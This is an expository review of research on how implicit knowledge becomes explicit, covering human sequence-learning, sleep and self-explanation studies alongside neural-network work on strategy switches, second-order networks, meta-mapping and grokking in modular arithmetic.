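Peter Frensch, Hilde Haider and colleagues explain the step from implicit to explicit knowledge with the unexpected-event hypothesis. Implicit learning changes how a person performs, and the person may notice the change, for example when they press the right key before the target has appeared. If this surprises them, they look for a reason. They may then discover the sequence and so learn it a second time, in a form they can report. On this view, their search can't draw on what they learned implicitly, so the implicit knowledge isn't recoded.

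Esser and Haider (2017), in *The Emergence of Explicit Knowledge in a Serial Reaction Time Task*, tested this hypothesis against gradual strengthening. Their participants used six keys. On about half the trials the correct key followed a fixed order (1-6-4-2-3-5), and on the rest it was random. One group got the two kinds of trial in alternating blocks, and the other got them mixed together. Both groups had nearly the same number of fixed-order trials, so the associations should have been about equally strong. But only the blocked group had much chance to notice that the task sometimes felt easier.

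After training, participants saw a question mark in place of some targets. They predicted the next key and bet 1 or 50 cents on their prediction. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, because the same key never came up twice in a row. Someone with only implicit knowledge should beat this rate without betting more on correct predictions, while someone with explicit knowledge should also bet more when they are right.

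| Training | Correct predictions | High bets when right | High bets when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, mixed | 25.7% | 55.7% | 58.8% |
| Experiment 1, blocks of 22 trials | 28.5% | 48.5% | 46.3% |
| Experiment 3, mixed | 23.0% | 59.8% | 58.7% |
| Experiment 3, blocks of 88 trials | 41.5% | 65.8% | 48.4% |

With blocks of 22 trials, both groups learned about the same amount and neither bet sensibly. In a separate experiment with blocks of this length, the blocked group said the regular runs felt more fluent in 49 of 76 comparisons, and the mixed group said so in 39 of 80. With blocks of 88 trials, the blocked group made far more correct predictions and knew when to trust them.

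A simple strengthening account does not predict this, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. Esser and Haider found equal implicit learning only with short blocks, while the advantage in explicit knowledge appeared only with long ones. In the last experiment, the mixed group's reaction times showed no sign that they had learned the sequence. A run of 88 regular trials also repeats the six-key sequence more than fourteen times in a row, so anyone who looks for it has a good chance of finding it. The mixed group might have searched just as hard and failed. Esser and Haider reply that the final test contained only regular trials, so people who already suspected a sequence should have begun to find it there, but the mixed group did not.

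The result may also be consistent with redescription, because the blocked group could perform the sequence fluently for long stretches, which is close to the mastery the theory requires.

Other experiments separate the two theories better. Haider and Frensch found that people gained more explicit knowledge when the timing of the task let them respond too early. The advantage disappeared when the experimenters offered a simpler explanation for the early responses, such as lapses of attention. This would be expected if people are searching for an explanation, because a satisfactory one would end the search. It is hard to see why the explanation would matter if an internal process recodes the skill once it is stable.

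Schwager, Rünger and colleagues (2012), in *Data-driven sequence learning or search*, varied the amount of training and the presence of unexpected events separately, and their results also favoured the unexpected-event hypothesis. According to Esser and colleagues, people in that study learned a new sequence after an unexpected event just as well as the one they had practised. This is the most direct evidence against redescription in these studies, because if explicit knowledge were a recoding of implicit knowledge, people should have learned the practised sequence better. However, a short sequence may be so easy to learn deliberately that the advantage of practice was too small to detect.

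Neither the unexpected-event hypothesis nor redescription requires failure. Under the hypothesis, people can also be surprised by how well they are doing. The hypothesis is harder to apply to the French children who began to say *un de mouchoir*, because nothing in Karmiloff-Smith's account suggests that a change in their own performance had surprised them.

### Public words as labels

Clark and Karmiloff-Smith argued that human language is a product of the capacity for redescription. Dennett's reply, *Learning and Labeling* (1993), suggests that redescription may instead grow out of the child's developing use of words.

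Dennett's account starts with a mother who says, "Hot! Don't touch the stove!" The child repeats the sounds near the stove, and at other times too, with little idea of what they mean. Dennett thinks that children pick up a general habit of commenting on what they do, in a mixture of nonsense, half-understood words and words they know. Once a sound is familiar, the child can recall it away from the stove and use it to think about a piece of experience that was previously tied to one situation. Later the child can leave out the sound and use silent, private labels, which he identifies with concepts. The child can then compare and reflect on these labels.

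A label must be easy to recognise for this to work. Dennett imagines someone searching thousands of shoeboxes for a key. A check mark on each box already searched saves a lot of effort, but a faint smudge would not, because a box might have one by accident. Words make good labels because they are distinctive and have no natural connection with what they stand for.

This fills a gap in the theory of redescription, which needs some way for a child to pick out part of a skill before understanding it. Dennett compares labels to high-speed photographs. A camera records an event without understanding it, and scientists can then study the event at leisure. Likewise, a child can store a word first and work out its significance later.

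Dennett offers no experiment and presents all this as speculation, but his account, unlike redescription, predicts that a creature without language should be unable to redescribe its knowledge. A polar bear, for example, copes expertly with many kinds of snow but, in Dennett's view, cannot consider snow in general. Karmiloff-Smith's studies cannot test this prediction, because all the children in them could already talk.

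Animals provide some evidence against the strongest version of Dennett's account. The monkeys that Bernardi and colleagues studied represented a hidden context in an abstract format and acted on it without having words for it. Dennett himself notes that a rat in a maze learns how to get to the food, not just a series of leg movements. So knowledge can become available for new uses without language. Lombrozo's *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (2024) suggests that rats might reach the first explicit level, E1, by mental simulation, while only humans reach E3, the level that supports verbal report. Dennett's account is more plausible for E3 than for redescription as a whole.

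### Sleeping on a problem and explaining it to oneself

The theories above differ over what turns implicit knowledge into explicit knowledge. A related question is whether people can reach an explicit rule just by processing information they already have. Sleep seems to be a good test, because a sleeper receives almost no new information.

Researchers have used the number reduction task to study this question. In each trial, people apply two simple rules to a string of digits, step by step, to produce seven responses, the last of which is the solution. *Differential Associations of Early- and Late-Night Sleep with Functional Brain States* (2010) explains that the last three responses always mirror the three before them, in the pattern ABCDDCB. The second response therefore matches the solution, and anyone who realises this can stop after two. The digits change from trial to trial, so remembering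 particular strings doesn't reveal the pattern. People can also perform the task correctly for as long as they like without discovering the pattern, which makes the task a reasonable test of what happens after mastery.

In 2004, Ullrich Wagner and colleagues reported that people who slept between two sessions were much more likely to discover the shortcut. Verleger, Rose and colleagues (2013), in *Insights into sleep's role for insight*, wrote that sleep tripled the rate of discovery from a base of about 20%. Later results have been mixed. *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of 'aha' moments* (2025) cites one study that found a similar benefit from a nap, and others that found no benefit or no difference between sleep and quiet rest. Its own experiment, which used a perceptual task, found that N2 sleep, a stage of non-dreaming sleep, makes insight more likely.

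*Overnight exposure to pink noise could jeopardize sleep-dependent insight and pattern detection* (2023) tried to replicate the original effect. Four people who slept in silence discovered the rule (18%), compared with one who slept with pink noise playing (4%) and none who stayed awake. The difference between silent sleep and waking was in the expected direction but was not statistically significant, even on a one-tailed test (p = 0.09). The silent sleepers also did no better than the base rate in the earlier research. The benefit of sleep may be real, but its size is very uncertain.

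Even if sleep reliably helps, it may not do so by recoding the task. It might instead strengthen what people have learned, as Cleeremans's account would suggest, or leave them more alert and better able to search for a rule the next day.

The evidence on self-explanation is easier to interpret. Michelene Chi and colleagues observed in 1989 that good students spent more time than poor ones explaining texts and examples to themselves. Good students might do this because they already understand more, so later experiments, including one by Chi's group in 1994, prompted some students to explain. According to Lombrozo's review, explaining improved learning and helped most with problems that went beyond the material studied. In other experiments she reviews, people who explained while learning new categories were more likely than controls to form abstract representations and find broad patterns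 in the examples.

Learners who explain something without feedback receive no new facts. Lombrozo attributes the gain from explaining to a change of format that makes existing information easier to use, much as converting a Roman numeral to Arabic numerals makes it easier to see whether the number is even. This is re-representation in the general sense, and it supports the idea that recoding can aid transfer.

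It differs from Karmiloff-Smith's theory because the students had not yet mastered the material, and many explained because someone told them to. A 2013 experiment by Joseph Williams and colleagues, which Lombrozo cites, found that explaining can also lead people to overgeneralise a pattern that has exceptions. The children in Karmiloff-Smith's block study made much the same mistake when they put every block on the bar at its centre.

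People who explain their own behaviour can also arrive at a true belief about the world, even if they are wrong about why they acted. Lombrozo describes a child who checks inside a shoe before putting it on because others in the family do. Asked why, the child says there might be spiders. That may well be why the family checks, in which case the child has learned something useful, even though the child's own checking came from imitation.

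### Sudden switches from gradual learning

Insights often seem to arrive all at once, which people have taken as a sign of a special process. Esser and colleagues point out that some participants' reaction times drop abruptly during sequence learning, and that most of these participants can state the sequence afterwards. This fits the unexpected-event hypothesis, in which a successful search changes how a person does the task. It would also fit a recoding that makes a whole rule available at once. But Esser and colleagues concede that a slow process can also produce a sudden transition.

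*Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks* (Löwe, Touzo and colleagues, 2023) compared 99 people with 99 very small networks on the same task. The people saw a cloud of moving dots and learned from feedback which of two keys to press. At first only the direction of motion mattered, and on the hardest trials so few dots moved together that people were right only about 60% of the time. Halfway through, without warning, the colour of the dots also began to predict the answer. Colour was easy to see, so anyone who used it could do well on every trial.

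To identify sudden improvements, Löwe and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's accuracy on the hardest trials. They counted an improvement as sudden if it was steeper than any in a control group for whom colour never became useful. By this criterion, 49 of the 99 people improved suddenly, after an average delay of 130 trials. Among the networks, 46 did so, after an average delay of 175 trials.

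Each network had one input for motion and one for colour. It multiplied each input x by a weight w and a gate g, and the sign of the total determined its answer:

s = g_m w_m x_m + g_c w_c x_c + noise.

Gradient descent adjusted both weights and gates after each trial, with some random noise added to every adjustment. Regularisation also pulled the gates, but not the weights, towards zero. Leaving out the noise, the updates for colour were:

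change in w_c = α g_c x_c (y − s)

change in g_c = α w_c x_c (y − s) − α λ sign(g_c).

Here y is the correct answer (+1 or −1), α is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the pull on the gates. The size of the gate affects how fast the weight learns, and vice versa. While the gate is almost closed, errors barely change the weight, which mostly drifts with the noise. Once both have moved away from zero, each speeds up the other's learning, so rapid change follows a long period with no visible progress.

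Löwe and colleagues used a colour input of about 0.22 and a λ of 0.07. With these settings, when y is +1 and the other quantities are positive, the error outweighs the pull towards zero and the gate starts to open only if w_c(y − s) is greater than 0.07/0.22, or about 0.32. When colour first became useful, the colour weight averaged 1.2 in networks that later switched and 0.4 in the others. With a weight of 1.2, the gate starts to open when s falls short of the correct answer by more than about 0.27. With a weight of 0.4, the shortfall has to exceed about 0.8, which is almost as large as if the network had produced no answer at all.

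Löwe and colleagues say that the switching networks had "silent knowledge" of colour, hidden behind closed gates. The description fits what happened after colour stopped being random, because within five trials these networks were learning more about colour than the others, well before their accuracy improved. It is misleading for the starting weights, because a larger weight at that point was a chance advantage and contained no knowledge of the rule. The starting weights did have a causal effect on switching. When Löwe and colleagues gave new networks the average starting weights of the switchers, the share with a sudden switch rose from 46.5% to 70.7%. Without noise in the updates, no networks switched suddenly.

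The networks had no process for monitoring performance, searching for rules or recoding old knowledge, and they used the same learning rule before, during and after the switch. So a sudden change in strategy after a long delay, in some learners but not others, does not by itself show that such a process exists. This weakens the case for redescription, which relies heavily on changes in behaviour that seem to come from within. It also removes one reason to prefer the unexpected-event hypothesis to gradual strengthening.

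People may not switch in the same way as these networks. Löwe and colleagues chose the learning rate to match the average speed of human learning, and the share of networks that switched ranged from none to all depending on the noise level. The close match between 46 and 49 is therefore weak evidence that people and networks share a mechanism. In people, only some learners switched, and they did so after a delay. Networks with a different penalty on the gates, or none, did not reproduce this pattern, and only 18 of 99 larger networks with a hidden layer switched suddenly. The environment also changed partway through, so the networks learned a new fact about colour and did not just recode old knowledge.

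Löwe and colleagues make a claim only about behaviour, not about what insight feels like. In a questionnaire after the task, 57 people said they had used colour, including 39 of the 49 who had switched suddenly. The other ten sudden switchers did not report using it, and 18 people reported using it without a switch steep enough to count as sudden. The strict criterion for suddenness may explain some of the 18. Even so, an abrupt change in behaviour was an imperfect guide to what people could report. The networks had no way to report anything, so they can model only the change in behaviour.

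## Have networks been built that redescribe their own knowledge?

Clark and Karmiloff-Smith (1993), in *The Cognizer's Innards*, argued that ordinary neural networks do not redescribe what they have learned. A trained network can use its knowledge only to perform the task, so in their terms the knowledge is in the network but not *for* the network. The network's learning ends there, whereas a child who has mastered a task is about to start redescribing what they know.

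One of their examples was McClelland's model of the balance scale, a task for which Siegler had described a series of rules. The network learned from balance problems. Its answers depended at first on the number of weights and later also on their distance from the fulcrum, the same order in which children come to use the two. McClelland recalls that after he presented the model in Oxford in 1987, Karmiloff-Smith told him it might explain the implicit part of the problem but left out the more important part, redescription.

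*Consciousness and metarepresentation* (Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali, 2007) makes the same point with a network that Geoffrey Hinton built in 1986. Given a person and a relationship, such as Maria and "wife", the network had to name the other person, Roberto. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked Maria as Italian. After training, some hidden units nevertheless responded to nationality or age. Later layers used this information to complete family relationships, so the information was explicit for those layers in the functional sense. But the network couldn't use it for anything else, such as sorting people by country.

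### Pruning a copy or adding a process

Clark and Karmiloff-Smith proposed a way to build a network that redescribes its knowledge, but they did not build one. They suggested keeping a trained network and skeletonising a copy, using a method that Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky had published in 1989. Skeletonisation removes the units that matter least to a trained network's performance, so the copy would have fewer units, and other processes might be able to use its parts more easily.

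In *Cognizers’ Innards and Connectionist Nets*, Abrahamsen doubted that pruning a copy of the network would produce transfer, because the copy would have to grow its missing units back to learn a new task of similar complexity. She was also unsure whether pruning would recover the steps of a procedure that the network had fused together.

Children also seem to copy something smaller than a whole network. When Abrahamsen and a colleague asked six-year-olds to use dolls to show a grandmother, many chose a child and a grey-haired woman, as if they had copied their idea of a mother and made her older. In a network, the copied idea would correspond to the activity that one word produces. Later, Do and colleagues found that pruning can make a network's features more orderly, which supports part of the proposal, but they did not measure transfer.

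Abrahamsen's own account needs no new representations. Suppose a child has the concept of a leg before learning to draw people. Practice turns the drawing into a single routine, and the child can no longer connect the concept to the step that draws legs. Later the child develops a general process that matches the old concept to that part of the routine, and can then leave a leg out. Abrahamsen saw one difficulty, which is that a general process should make many skills flexible at about the same time, whereas Karmiloff-Smith held that each skill changes on its own schedule. But Abrahamsen thought the ages in Karmiloff-Smith's data were similar enough across several skills to leave the question open.

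Anyone designing a network can either recode its knowledge or leave that knowledge unchanged and add a process that can use it.

### New units on top of old ones

Brook (1998), in *Cascade-Correlation as a Model of Representational Redescription*, tested an architecture that keeps earlier representations in place, as Karmiloff-Smith's theory requires. Cascade-correlation, which Scott Fahlman and Christian Lebiere introduced in 1990, starts with no hidden units. When the error stops falling, the algorithm adds a hidden unit that receives the inputs and the outputs of all earlier hidden units, then freezes that unit's incoming weights. Later units can therefore recode what earlier ones compute without overwriting it.

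Brook trained these networks on a model of children's comprehension of French articles. The role of the article representations changed during training, and the networks made errors that Brook interpreted as signs of redescription. A version for sequences learned to count small series and compare their sizes. Brook used transfer between such tasks to judge how accessible the knowledge had become.

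Some transfer occurred, but a further study with formal grammars suggested that it depended on perceptual similarity between the tasks, as it does in other networks that learn from correct answers. The rival account would predict this, because it attributes success on new problems to their resemblance to the training examples. Redescription, however, should also help when two tasks share a structure but look different.

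Brook supplied the tasks, and the rule for adding units came from the algorithm. This rule conflicts with the theory, because the network adds units while it is still making errors and stops once it succeeds. In children, success is supposed to allow redescription to start.

### Networks that bet on another network's answers

Cleeremans and colleagues instead added a *second-order* network, whose input is the activity of the original, *first-order* network. In one simulation, the first-order network had 20 inputs for the shape of a digit, five hidden units and ten outputs, one for each digit. After each digit, the program copied the five hidden activations to the second-order network, which learned to reproduce the state of all 35 first-order units.

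Cleeremans and colleagues measured each network's error as a share of its error before training. The first-order network improved faster at first, but the second-order network overtook it after 50 to 100 passes through the ten digits, when the first-order network's error was still at least 40% of its starting value. They conclude that some learned knowledge becomes available to a higher-order system early on, as soon as the hidden patterns are fairly stable. If so, a network's knowledge can be re-represented before the network has mastered its task.

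The crossing point is weak evidence for this, because the two networks had different tasks. Five of the second-order network's 35 targets were its own inputs, and another ten were outputs that the first-order network computed from those inputs. The researchers also chose the targets in advance.

Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010), in *Know thyself*, gave the second-order network a more useful task: betting high when the first-order network was right and low when it was wrong. They modelled experiments in which people bet on their own answers. One participant had blindsight, meaning that after brain damage he could locate faint stimuli well above chance in a region where he reported seeing nothing, but he bet badly. Other participants had learned an artificial grammar from strings of letters and bet badly until the experimenters told them the rules.

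In both simulations, the first-order network learned to reproduce its input. *Comparator* units with fixed connections subtracted each output from the matching input, and the second-order network used these differences to choose a bet. To simulate blindsight, Pasquali and colleagues added noise to the stimuli. In the grammar simulation, they trained the first-order network briefly to model implicit knowledge and longer to model explicit knowledge. They ran 15 networks in each condition. A bet was advantageous if it was high after a right answer or low after a wrong one. The percentages of high bets below follow from their published results.

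| Condition | Correct answers | High bets when right | High bets when wrong | Advantageous bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blindsight, noisy stimuli | 78.5% | 36.9% | 9.3% | 48.5% |
| Blindsight, clear stimuli | 80.0% | 63.1% | 22.5% | 66.0% |
| Grammar, short training | 72.0% | 50.7% | 30.4% | 56.0% |
| Grammar, long training | 98.0% | 64.8% | 25.0% | 65.0% |

On noisy stimuli, the networks were about four times as likely to bet high when they were right as when they were wrong. Evidently they could distinguish right answers from wrong ones but were biased toward low bets. Pasquali and colleagues say that these networks bet at chance, because only 48.5% of their bets were advantageous. But that percentage depends on both the ability to judge and the bias toward high or low bets. After long grammar training, for example, a network that always bet high would have scored 98%, far more than the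 65% the actual networks achieved.

Timmermans, Schilbach and colleagues (2012), in *Higher order thoughts in action*, later used signal detection theory to separate sensitivity from caution. They found that noise left the blindsight networks' sensitivity intact but made them bet very cautiously.

Pasquali and colleagues also used the grammar simulation to test whether betting transfers to new material. They first trained both networks on random patterns, only half of which the first-order network was learning. They then reset the first-order network and froze the second-order one. The second-order network had therefore never learned to bet on grammatical strings, yet its bets still distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The skill transferred, although this depended on the researchers' choice of a very general pretraining task.

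When Timmermans and colleagues tested these networks after every block of grammar training, the bets became more sensitive as the first-order network learned, even though the second-order network's weights no longer changed. So a system can get better at judging its own answers just because its input signal has become clearer, without any new recoding.

### What a network that predicts errors has recoded

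Timmermans and colleagues argue that the second-order network redescribes the first-order network's error as a pattern of activation instead of a single number. The pattern does carry more detail. But if the comparator units only subtract, they add no usable information for a linear reader. Let x_i be an input, o_i the matching output and w_i the weight on their difference. Then

Σ w_i (x_i − o_i) = Σ w_i x_i − Σ w_i o_i.

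The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the original activations, so a linear reader connected directly to them could place the same bets. The subtraction makes learning easier, because the reader has to find one weight for each pair instead of two, but it gives the reader no new information.

A second-order network of this kind also represents only how accurate the answers are. It does not represent which letters can follow which, so it could not state a rule of the grammar or use one for another task. Esser and colleagues object to Cleeremans's theory of consciousness on the grounds that knowing that one knows is different from knowing the rule, and the same objection applies here. Timmermans and colleagues acknowledge that the second-order network also cannot influence the first-order one. Its judgements therefore cannot make the original skill more flexible.

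In another simulation, the second-order network did take the first-order network's hidden units as input. The first-order network learned to choose among four decks of cards with different wins and losses, and the second-order network learned to bet on whether the chosen card would win. With a low learning rate, good betting lagged behind good choices, as it does in people who have not had to think about their strategy. With a high learning rate, the lag was short. The researchers set the rate, so they also determined the length of the lag.

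Pasquali and colleagues do not think that the version that reads the hidden units gives the system knowledge of its own knowledge, because its second-order network is part of the causal chain that produces the answer. The comparator is outside that chain, as they require, but it receives only inputs and outputs, so an outside observer who could see them could bet just as well.

Cleeremans (2011) concedes that redescription alone is not enough, because every layer of an ordinary network redescribes its input. He also holds that only patterns of activation can be directly available to consciousness, and that knowledge in connection weights never can. *Meta-representations as representations of processes* proposes a stricter standard, that a second system should represent the computation a network performs and not just the states it passes through. For example, the second system could encode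 the network's weights, or many of its inputs and outputs together, as a point in a space where it can compare different networks.

A network that predicts errors has therefore re-represented whether an answer is likely to be right, but it has not redescribed the knowledge that produced the answer.

### Turning a winning strategy into a losing one

Lampinen and McClelland (2020), in *Transforming task representations to perform novel tasks*, built networks in which a pattern of activation stands for a whole task, such as playing poker. One part of the system produces this pattern from examples of the task or from a short description. Another part, called a hypernetwork, uses the pattern to adjust the weights of a task network, which then performs the task.

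Because a task is now a pattern, a network can transform it like any other input. Lampinen and McClelland call such a transformation a *meta-mapping*. To teach the system to switch from winning to losing, they gave it pairs of patterns, one for winning a game and one for losing the same game, and trained it to turn the first into the second by reducing the distance between its output and the correct pattern. At test, the system applied the transformation to the pattern for winning at poker, and the resulting pattern set the weights for losing at poker, which the system had never tried to do.

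The system learned five simple card games, each in eight variants, except for the variants of poker in which the goal was to lose. When it then had to lose at poker, it earned on average 85% of what an optimal player would. Nineteen people who had learned to win a similar game averaged 64%, both when they tried to win and when they were told to lose.

In another experiment, the tasks were to compute polynomials in four variables, and the transformations included squaring a polynomial or multiplying it by a constant. On a scale where 0% is as good as always answering zero and 100% is perfect, the system scored 89.0% on new polynomials and 85.5% on transformations that it had not practised and had to infer from examples. Using the original pattern without transforming it gave 4.3% and 19.3%, respectively.

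An experiment with simple video games came closest to isolating the effect of the transformation. The system moved around a small room, collecting objects of one colour or pushing them off the edge, while avoiding objects of another colour. In training, red was always good and blue always bad, but for four other pairs of colours, the system practised with each colour as the good one. It was then tested with blue as good and red as bad. The table shows average reward as a percentage of the best possible.

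| How the system approached the new task | Collecting | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Transformed a pattern built from examples | 88.0% | 71.7% |
| Transformed a pattern built from a description | 69.2% | 74.9% |
| Followed a description of the new task, with no transformation | −92.8% | −79.7% |

The negative scores suggest that networks using only the description kept pursuing red. These networks had not practised transformations, and this practice might have improved their task patterns in general. Lampinen and McClelland also tested descriptions alone in a system that had practised transformations, and found no significant improvement. This is close to a fixed-data comparison, because the training was the same and only the way of producing the task pattern differed. Some of the averages are uncertain, however. The 95% interval for pushing with patterns built from examples runs from 42.0%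 to 94.6%.

The advantage also depended on the task. In an experiment on recognising shapes and colours, descriptions alone worked about as well as transformations. Each new concept closely resembled some of the trained ones, and transformations helped more when the resemblance was weaker. Similarity to the training data can therefore explain some transfer, as the rival account holds, but it does not easily explain the results with the reversed colours.

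These experiments are good evidence that a suitable format can produce transfer. The task pattern also meets much of the causal test, because replacing it changes the behaviour without further training. But the experiments do not show a network reorganising knowledge it already had. In Karmiloff-Smith's theory, the learner derives a description from a procedure it already has, whereas here the pattern comes first and sets the weights that carry out the procedure. The transformation is closer to Abrahamsen's alternative, in which a new process makes flexible use of an existing representation.

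### Who starts the recoding

McClelland regards the task pattern as a more explicit version of knowledge that might otherwise be implicit in the weights, but he does not think the system achieves what Karmiloff-Smith described. She saw redescription as an active process that comes from within the learner, and McClelland writes that Lampinen carried out that process in these experiments. The researchers decided tasks should have patterns, paired the winning games with the losing ones, and told the system when to switch. McClelland believes people can do this for themselves, but wrote in 2021 that existing network architectures had not yet captured this ability.

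The European robotics project DREAM tried to have the machine do more of this work. *DREAM Architecture* (Doncieux, Bredeche and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot controlled by three loops. An operational loop carries out a known behaviour, and a learning loop finds new behaviours using the states and actions the robot can currently represent. A slower redescription loop changes those states and actions. For example, a robot that starts with raw camera images and motor commands might learn to represent the position of an object and the action of pushing it, which would make tasks involving that object much easier to learn.

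Redescription here is meant partly to solve tasks the robot has failed at, and partly to handle familiar tasks more efficiently. Only the second purpose resembles redescription after success. The designers supply some representations at the start, because an arm that moves at random rarely touches anything and collects little useful data. Doncieux and colleagues intend the robot to outgrow these representations and build new ones from its raw sensor and motor signals.

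A robot that keeps exploring gathers more data, so better performance on a later task could come from recoding or from the extra experience. To separate the two, researchers could stop the exploration, run the redescription loop only on recorded experience, and compare the robot with one that has the same recordings but keeps its old states and actions.

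## Does longer training on the same data reorganise knowledge so that it transfers?

The simplest test with fixed data is to keep training a network on examples it already answers correctly. Usually little changes, but in some cases the network starts to answer new questions correctly long after it has stopped making mistakes on the old ones. Researchers call this *grokking*. Karmiloff-Smith's theory predicts the same order, with mastery first and flexibility later, without any new examples in between.

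*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported that a network can start to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. It studied small transformers trained to fill in blanks in arithmetic tables, including one for division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 works like a clock with 97 hours, where the count returns to 0 after 96. Each number was an arbitrary symbol to the network, so it could learn how the numbers are related only from the equations. The network trained on half of the table and fitted it within 1,000 steps. After 100,000 steps, it still showed almost no ability on the other half. After nearly a million, it got almost all of that half right.

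The delay depends on how much of the table the network is trained on. With plenty of examples, accuracy on new problems rises together with accuracy on the training problems. With fewer examples, the delay grows quickly. In one task, the table listed the results of combining two rearrangements of five objects. When the network was trained on 25–30% of this table, a further 1% cut in the training data lengthened the delay by 40–50%. Longer training can therefore make up for missing data, up to a point. On a more complicated operation, x³ + xy² + y, the network never generalised within the training budget, even when trained on 95% of the table.

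### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. They also used *weight decay*, which penalises large weights.

The trained network turns each number into an angle. A number a becomes the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), which is a point on a circle. Here w is a multiple of 2π/113, so 113 steps bring the point back to where it started. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two rotations, and the network does this with two identities from school trigonometry:

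cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

For every possible answer c, the network then computes a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct sum. Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. With w = 2π/7, each step is about 51.4°, so 5 sits at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. The first two identities give a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97, which is the point at 102.9°, where 2 sits. The scores are:

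| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

If the network used only one value of w, some wrong answers modulo 113 would score 0.998, almost tying with the right answer's score of 1. The network in the main experiment added the scores for five values of w: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times 2π/113. If the five carry equal weight, the right answer scores 5 in total, while an answer that is too large by one scores about −2.

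This is a change of format in the sense of usable information. XOR is addition modulo 2, and a linear reader can't do modular addition from the original symbols for the same reason it can't do XOR. Once an earlier layer has computed cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), the last step is only a weighted sum. The network also uses this format. The loss rose sharply when Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the output, and it fell by 70% when they removed everything except the five.

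### Why the progress stays hidden

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies mattered, they could measure how much the network depended on them at earlier checkpoints. They deleted the five frequencies and measured the loss on the training sums, which should rise only if the network is computing by rotation. They also kept the five and deleted the rest, which should give a low loss only if the rotation method already works.

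| Epochs | Training loss | Training loss without the five frequencies | Loss with only the five | Loss on new sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | falls | falls | stays high | stays high |
| 1,400–9,400 | flat | rises | starts to fall | flat |
| 9,400–14,000 | flat | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

During the middle period, which lasted eight thousand epochs, the network gradually switched from recalling memorised answers to the training sums to computing them. The answers themselves hardly changed, so its accuracy did not reveal the switch.

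The accuracy on new sums lags because it depends only on which answer scores highest. Stored answers are no help with a new sum, but they still add to the scores and can push a wrong answer to the top. Suppose they give a wrong answer a score of 3. Rotation can then raise the right answer's score from 0 to 2.9 without any effect on accuracy, and the small step from 2.9 to 3.1 turns the error into a success. Meanwhile weight decay shrinks the stored answers, which lowers the bar for many sums at about the same time. Nanda and colleagues found that the sudden rise came in this last period, after the rotation circuit had formed. (A *circuit* is a part of a network that carries out one computation.)

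*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, describes grokking as the setting where such measures of hidden progress have worked most completely. However, researchers derive these measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages of its training, and Nanda and colleagues had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

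It is less clear whether the network recoded its stored answers. It was trained on the same sums throughout, so it may have learned rotation directly from them, as a second solution alongside the first. But it could already reproduce every training answer, so in some sense the examples gave it no new information. The result is old knowledge in a new format, even if the network did not derive the new format from the old one. Training also removes most of the earlier representation, whereas redescription in children leaves it in place.

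### Why weight decay favours the general solution, and when it doesn't

A network that already gets every training example right would seem to have no reason to change. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, locate the reason in weight decay. The network minimises

loss = prediction error + α × ½‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights and α sets the strength of the decay. The prediction error keeps falling slightly as the network grows more confident, which means larger *logits* (the scores it gives to possible answers before it converts them into probabilities). Larger logits usually need larger weights, and these cost more. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from small weights.

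Suppose a memorising circuit needs weights of size 10 to reach a certain confidence, and a general circuit needs only 6. The penalties are 50α and 18α. Shifting from the memorising circuit to the general one leaves the training answers unchanged and lowers the loss by 32α, so gradient descent continues the shift. This produces grokking only if the general circuit is also slower to learn, because otherwise the network would generalise from the start. In a small simulation with two lookup tables of adjustable strength, Varma and colleagues found that grokking disappeared when they removed either the difference in efficiency or the difference in speed.

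The general circuit's advantage depends on the amount of data. A memorising circuit has to store each extra training example, so it needs larger weights to keep the same confidence, whereas a general circuit can handle the example without larger weights. Below some critical number of examples, memorising therefore needs smaller weights than generalising. Varma and colleagues tested the two parts of this argument separately. They found that networks trained on random labels, which can only be memorised, needed larger weights as the dataset grew, while networks that relied on rotation did not.

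Varma and colleagues tested two predictions that follow from this. The first was that a network that has grokked should go back to memorising if its training continues on too few examples. It did, and they call this ungrokking. Accuracy on the remaining problems fell to near zero once the subset was small enough, and the size at which this happened did not depend on the strength of the weight decay. The second prediction was that near this critical size, some networks should end up with a mixture of the two circuits. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six settled at middling accuracy, including the one shown in the paper, which settled at 83%.

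Ungrokking is some evidence against the idea that going over old knowledge tends to make it more general. The network began with a rule that worked on all inputs and lost it, even though it was then trained only on correct examples of that rule. Further training moved the network towards the more efficient solution, and the data determined which solution that was.

Weight decay doesn't fully explain grokking. Power and colleagues used none in their million-step run, although the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained did not grok without some form of regularisation. Varma and colleagues call grokking without weight decay the biggest limitation of their account, and suspect that gradient descent has a bias similar to that of weight decay. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) argues that weight decay isn't necessary for the delay, though it can change the delay or determine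 whether a model reaches a given accuracy at all.

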